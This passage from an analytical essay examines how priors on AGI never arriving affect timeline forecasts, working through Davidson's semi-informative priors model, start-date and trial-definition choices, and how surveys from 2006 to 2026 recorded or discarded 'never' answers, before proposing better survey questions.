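Davidson finds the updates at the bottom of the table too large to be believable, and treats them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and slight evidence against anything above 1/100. This is a fair way to test a prior if the question is what someone in 1956 would have concluded on being told that 64 failures were coming. But nobody answering that question today can forget that the failures happened. Someone who lowers the first-trial probability because AGI has not arrived, and then updates on the same fact, counts that evidence twice.

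### When the count begins

The number of failures depends on the start date. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but considers others. These include 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The table applies the same formula to these dates, again with an initial probability of 20% on "impossible".

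| Start | Failed trials by 2020 | Weight on "impossible", 1/300 | Weight on "impossible", 1/10 | AGI by 2036, 1/300 | AGI by 2036, 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 21% | 45% | 3.8% | 20% |
| 1956 | 64 | 23% | 67% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| 1650 | 370 | 36% | 91% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 5000 BC, weighted years | 203 | 30% | 85% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 5000 BC, equal years | 7,020 | 86% | 99.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

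The last row follows from implausibly treating a year in the Bronze Age as being as good an opportunity to build AGI as 2019. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year by its technological progress, measured by growth in French income per head. All the years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as only 139 trials, and the results move back towards those for a 1956 start.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying the start date within the plausible range changes the weight on "impossible" by no more than 15 percentage points. With a probability of 1/10, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than triples the forecast. A late start and a high first-trial probability together imply that AGI is fairly easy but that nobody had a proper chance to build it until recently, so the record before 2000 is no evidence against it.

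Counting trials by resources instead of years has the opposite effect, because resources have grown fast. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, the weight on "impossible" rises from 20% to 28%. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single system. If doubling that amount is as likely to produce AGI as doubling total research, the weight rises to 50%, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 22% to 11%.

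### Is the chance the same every year?

In the comments on a forum version of the explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader calls the assumption of a constant chance of success per trial nonsense. The reader argues that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had practically no chance of success, and that the chance stayed low until the prerequisites were in place, after which success became almost inevitable.

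Another commenter answers the critic with the example of Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials, each with much the same chance of working, and could have succeeded at once by trying carbonised cotton first. The critic replies that this covers only the last few years of a much longer history. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light, and working bulbs of other designs existed decades before Edison's. The critic's argument is stronger, because a constant chance may describe a search among candidates once the groundwork exists, but Davidson's model covers the whole period of effort, including the groundwork.

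Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and tests how much it matters. One alternative model assumes that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown constant chance. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the chance of AGI within the first 100 years is held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. If the achievements have to come one after another, the yearly chance stays low for longer, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

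These alternatives agree so well partly because they use no information about which achievements are complete, so they allow for the possibility that only one remains. Someone who knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years would get a much lower forecast. Davidson puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.8% in that case, even with a first-trial probability of 1/2 for each achievement.

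However, the objection changes the probability of never by only about three percentage points. The update depends on the research process only through S_u(t), the chance that AGI would still lie ahead by now if it is possible. With the same 25% chance of success within a century, S_u in 2020 is 0.85 if AGI requires two achievements and 0.88 if it requires ten. The weight on "impossible" rises from 20% to 23% in the first case and 22% in the second, almost the same as in the simple model. If the critic is right that success had no chance until recently, S_u is 1 and the weight stays at 20%.

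It matters far more for the forecast. In the critic's account, the chance of success jumps once the prerequisites exist, and a count of past failures cannot show how close that moment is. Judging that requires evidence about the state of the research, which Davidson's model excludes. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, presents the result as a starting point to be adjusted using what is known about AI itself.

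Such evidence also changes the lump of probability on "impossible". At 1/300, the 64 failures multiplied the odds of "impossible" by 1.21. Suppose the progress researchers made over the same period was three times as probable if AGI is possible as if it is not. That would divide the odds by three, and the final weight on "impossible" would be 9% instead of 23%. The factor of three is only an illustration, but even a factor of 1.3 would more than cancel the effect of the 64 failures.

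### Impossible, abandoned or merely very late

A lump of prior probability at p = 0 describes an event that cannot happen. But AGI might be possible and still never arrive, because governments ban it, researchers give up, or civilisation collapses first. Yearly trials do not capture this, since Davidson counts only years of sustained research. If research stops, so do the trials, and the probability that AGI never arrives is the chance that no trial succeeds before then. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and research certain from the start to end after 300 years, that chance would be 299/599, or about 50%, even without a lump.

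A very small p is also hard to distinguish from zero. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, AGI has a 3% chance of taking more than 10,000 years. With half a virtual success, which spreads the prior more widely, the chance is 12%. The extra prior mass near zero partly substitutes for a lump at zero. At a first-trial probability of 1/10, using half a virtual success cuts the final weight on "impossible" from 67% to 50%, because a very small p is now a more plausible explanation for the long wait.

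Slowing growth has a similar effect. Suppose each trial is a 1% increase in total research, and the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After 2100, each further 1% increase takes longer than the last. Davidson finds a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years, compared with about 0.02% if each trial is a year. The probability that AGI never arrives is still zero, because total research keeps growing without limit, but for practical purposes it is about 40%.

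A stated probability that an event will never happen may therefore combine very different beliefs. Davidson's weight on AGI being "impossible" explicitly includes the possibility that AGI is so hard, with so many separate requirements, that a century of work has a negligible chance of success. The weight is 10% in the central estimate, which averages over several kinds of trial and gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson sets the weight by intuition, noting that most experts think AGI is feasible and that the human brain shows general intelligence is physically possible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure would raise the weight from 10% to only 12%, so nearly all of the final weight comes from the initial judgement.

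## Surveyed beliefs that AGI will never arrive, used as priors

Davidson chose the weight on "impossible" by intuition. Surveys are another source for that number, though few ask for it directly. The most useful recent one is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AGI is before 2100 and, separately, in which year they would expect it if it does come.

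The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event to forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

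### Whether and when

The median expert gave this event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median answers to the two questions may come from different experts, but together they can be treated as the view of one hypothetical person. That person gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The overall median is therefore about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 as the panel's date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that it never arrives.

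That 20% can serve as the cure fraction, with "not before 2100" in place of "never". The next table keeps the panel's dates, changes only the starting probability, and applies the update rule for a single event that has not happened yet. It assumes probability is spread evenly between the dates.

| Chance of no AGI before 2100, as seen in 2026 | Overall median year | If nothing by 2039 | If nothing by 2050 | If nothing by 2065 |
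|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2052 | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 2057 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 2077 | 47% | 57% | 73% |

In every row, reaching 2050 without AGI doubles the odds that it will never arrive. The rows differ only in the prior, so three people who agreed about timing would all update their odds by the same factor after those 24 years, but their estimates would end up further apart than when they started.

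### What the other 20% contains

A panelist could have any of these outcomes in mind for the remaining 20%:

- AGI arrives after 2100.
- A system arrives that some experts call AGI, but half the panel never agrees.
- Research stops, because of a ban, a war or a collapse.
- AGI never arrives even though people keep trying.

Only the last is what most people mean by "impossible". A halt leads to "never" only if it is permanent, since a ban that lasts 50 years just delays the event. Disagreement over the definition is different again. The panel could reject a system because it fails in one occupation, costs six times as much as a person, or is not on sale. (The error can also go the other way, if half the panel agrees too soon.)

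The panel's answers are compatible with a zero probability that AGI never arrives. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and that the logarithm of the waiting time from 2026 has a normal distribution. With a median wait of 31 years and a standard deviation of 1.03 on the log scale, this person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050, 59% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These figures match the panel's to within a percentage point. The remaining 20% is split between the century after 2100, with about 15%, and later dates, with 5%.

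Someone else could give the same answers and mean that AGI will come before 2100 or not at all. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, the first person will still be certain that it is coming, while the second will be certain that it never will. This is the problem of short follow-up again, because the survival curve up to 2100 is compatible with any π from 0 to 20%.

### How earlier surveys handled "never"

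In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years", according to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

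The 41% is the share of people who picked "never" when they had to choose one of five answers, not a probability of "never". Someone who gave "never" a 35% chance and split the rest evenly between the four dates would have picked it, while someone who gave it 45% and put the other 55% on "more than 50 years" would not.

The share choosing "never" also depended on the question, ranging from 14% to 41% in the same audience on the same day. Of 89 people, 19 said we will never understand the mental steps of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 15 of 110 said the same about the brain's architecture. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" is a very demanding standard, and some who chose "never" may have been thinking of consciousness or emotion.

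In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. A quarter chose "never" and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that the question was ambiguous and the options too coarse to support many conclusions. Someone who expected superintelligence in 26 years and someone who almost ruled it out could both have chosen "more than 25 years".

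Müller and Bostrom's own poll, in 2012 and 2013, was better designed. They asked 170 people for the years by which the probability of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

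Those ticks do contain probabilities, or at least limits on them. A respondent who says the probability will never reach 50% must put more than 50% on the event never happening. If everyone who ticked the box at one mark also ticked it at the higher ones, the 170 sort into four groups:

| Answers | Respondents | Implied probability of never |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" at all three marks | 2 | 90% to 100% |
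| "Never" at 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| "Never" at 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| A year at every mark | 142 | 0% to 10% |

The mean is about 4% using the bottom of every range and about 18% using the top. Nearly half of the 18% comes from the 142 people who gave a year every time, because nobody asked whether their last 10% of probability meant "later" or "never".

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the results for the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of AGI. For a 90% chance, however, the published median of 2075 covers only the 142 respondents who named a year. If the 28 who answered "never" are counted as later than any date, the median of all 170 answers falls at the 60th percentile of the years named.

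Respondents were also inconsistent. When asked earlier which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8% of them (about 30 people) selected "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which success was 50% likely. Unless many of the 30 skipped that question, more than 20 of them named a year.

A smaller poll, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), gives a similar range. It collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference and invited people to answer "never". Two answers implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The same arithmetic gives a mean probability between 7% and 19% that it never arrives. Respondents in both polls were told to assume that nothing disastrous would interrupt research, so these ranges leave out most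 of what could halt it. The 2026 question, as published, has no such condition.

Walsh's survey of 301 experts and 548 readers of a news website offered "after 2100" and "never" as separate answers. Separating them was right, but the published results are medians, which don't show how many respondents chose each. For a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the medians were 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts. The last date on the list was 2100, so both medians must depend on whatever date Walsh assigned to "after 2100".

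### Curves with no room for never

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, and their headline forecasts assign zero probability to "never". For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution to them, and then averaged the fitted curves. A gamma distribution function always rises to 1, so each fitted curve gives the event a probability of 1 of eventually happening.

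The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, used the same method. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) replaced those answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the choice of number did not affect the results.

Suppose a hypothetical respondent puts the chance of full automation at 10% within 50 years and 50% within 100, and says it will never reach 90%. These answers imply a probability between 10% and 50% that full automation never happens. If "never" is coded as 100 million years, the least-squares gamma curve passes exactly through the first two points, and the third has no effect on it. The curve reaches 90% after 176 years and 99.7% after 300. Coding "never" as a billion years would produce the same curve.

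Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern in real answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma distribution raised it to 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, and the averaged forecast barely moved. This suggests that the choice of curve matters little for dates in this century, where most of the answers lie, but it does not recover any respondent's probability that AGI will never arrive.

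Adamczewski's averages of the raw answers also imply that few people typed "never". For full automation of labour, the mean answer at the 90% mark was 1.01 million years. If each "never" counts as 100 million years, at most about 1% of the answers at that mark were "never", with limits of 0.8% at the 50% mark and 0.5% at the 10% mark. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 16.5% ticked "never" at the 90% mark. Opinion may have changed in ten years, and the two definitions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that people choose "never" when a form offers it and rarely think of typing it into a box meant for a number.

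Doubt about full automation showed up in another form in 2023. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years instead of years for fixed probabilities. Their median probability of full automation within 50 years was only 10%, and at least 15% of them gave a probability of zero. In the published average of the fitted curves, the probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Part of that long tail probably exists because the curve fitting converted disbelief into very late dates.

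### Evidence other than waiting

The update rule uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. By early December 2026, seven months had passed since the panel answered. The panel's dates implied a roughly 1% chance that AGI would arrive in that time, assuming it arrives before 2100. Seven months without AGI therefore raise a 20% probability of no AGI this century to 20.2%.

Research progress during those seven months also changes the odds, as it would in Davidson's model. If the observed progress is twice as probable when AGI will arrive this century as when it won't, the odds of no AGI this century halve, and the 20% falls to about 11%. That is a much larger change than seven months without AGI would produce. A long stall in capabilities would raise the probability of no AGI, and its effect could also be larger than that of the waiting time.

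Recent AI progress has been faster than most people expected. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% by September.

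Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results in late 2025 had outpaced most of its panel's near-term forecasts. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment so far. This matters if AGI is defined to cover every non-physical occupation, because a system can solve famous math problems and still fail at parts of ordinary office work.

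Several prominent people have changed their forecasts since the panel answered. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. It also covers the many sceptics.

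These are individuals' public statements about dates. They make the panel's median of 2050 look outdated after only seven months, but a date does not show how much probability someone assigns to "never".

Earlier expected dates also make a long wait without AGI stronger evidence that it won't arrive this century. Suppose news of progress in 2026 halves someone's odds of "not before 2100", lowering the probability from 20% to 11%, and raises the chance of arrival by 2050, if AGI comes this century, from 50% to 80%. If 2050 then passes without AGI, their probability of none this century rises to 38%, compared with 33% for someone who kept the panel's original numbers.

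### Progress affects each part of the 20% differently

Fast progress is evidence against AGI being impossible or centuries away. It is much weaker evidence against a permanent halt or a panel that cannot agree, since very capable systems could lead to either. As an illustration, we divide the 20% equally between the four outcomes below. We assume that the observed progress is a quarter as probable under each of the first two outcomes as it is if AGI arrives before 2100, and just as probable under the other two as it is if AGI arrives before 2100.

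| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives despite continued research | 5% | 1.4% |
| Arrives after 2100 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Research halted | 5% | 5.4% |
| Panel never agrees | 5% | 5.4% |
| Panel agrees before 2100 | 80% | 86.5% |

The residual falls from 20% to 13.5%, and four-fifths of it now consists of halted research and disagreement.

Progress may also make a halt more likely. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Christiano has called for a pause until safety measures catch up. If such alarm doubled the "halted" part of the table, the residual would be 18%, close to its original value. But most of these people want a slower pace or a temporary stop, which would delay AGI rather than prevent it. Martin also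 argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives in the industry could make even a slowdown unlikely.

### How large should the prior on never be?

The main argument for a substantial prior on AGI never arriving is that research might stop for good first. If there is a 0.5% chance of this in each year before AGI, and research would otherwise take as long as the panel's dates imply, the chance that it stops first is about 13%, even if AGI is possible. Halving all the waiting times cuts that chance to about 7%, so this prior should depend on the prior on timing, contrary to the usual assumption that they are independent.

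A strict definition of AGI raises the probability of "never", because if machines must be able to do every occupation, a single exception means the definition isn't met. Large minorities of well-informed people also chose "never" in 2006 and 2016, but this is now only weak evidence because they answered before nearly all of the relevant progress.

The argument for a small prior is that "never" covers all future time, so a temporary obstacle only moves probability from this century to a later one. Because human brains exist, AGI would be impossible only in the sense that people could not build it at a competitive cost however long they tried. Recent progress makes that harder to believe. The panel's 20%, which someone might cite for a large prior, is consistent with a person assigning zero probability to "never".

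The second argument seems stronger for AGI in the ordinary sense. It is hard to justify putting more than a few per cent on impossibility without a specific reason to expect a barrier. If the total probability that AGI never arrives is higher than that, most of it has to come from the chance that development halts permanently, and AI researchers have no special knowledge about that. Someone who puts 5% on never and 15% on arrival after 2100 would still put only 8% on never if AGI had not arrived by 2050.

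A larger prior is reasonable for the event the panel forecast, because more things can prevent a vote than can prevent a technology. Using the 20% from that question as the probability that AGI is impossible would be a mistake.

### How to ask

The first step is to define the event. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, while the institute required a commercial product. A law against selling such systems would prevent the institute's event but not the one Grace and colleagues described. The definition should also specify whether respondents should assume that research continues, and who decides whether the event has happened.

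Resolving a question by vote means the forecast can eventually be scored, but it invites confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a different question from the same panel, about whether progress would be "rapid" by 2030. It distinguishes the probability of rapid progress, the way panelists will vote, and the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid". The institute asked for the percentage but described the answer as if it were the probability. If everyone were sure that 40% of the panel would choose "rapid", the right answer to the question would be 40%, while the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority, but that is still the probability of a vote outcome, not of AGI itself.

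Next comes the order. People should say whether the event will happen before they say when, and "never" should be a probability they state, not a box they tick. A short set of questions would be enough:

1. What is the probability that the event ever happens, however long it takes?
2. What is the probability that it happens before 2100?
3. If it never happens, how likely is it that people kept trying and failed, and how likely that research stopped?
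4. If it does happen, by which years would you put the chance at 25%, 50% and 75%?

The first two answers let an analyst distinguish "never" from "late", which the 2026 panel's answers do not. The third lets the analyst update the parts separately. The fourth gives the latency distribution, and the analyst can then fit a curve that plateaus below 1 instead of one that has to reach 1.

The wording of the question will still affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, people asked for probabilities at fixed years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities put it within 17. Asking half the sample each way would at least measure the effect.

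Respondents should also see what their answers imply before submitting them, much as the doctors forecasting survival saw and discussed one another's estimates. For example, someone might give an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives and a median year of 2050 if it does. These answers imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, there is a one in three chance it never will. If that looks wrong to them, they can change the 80% or the date.
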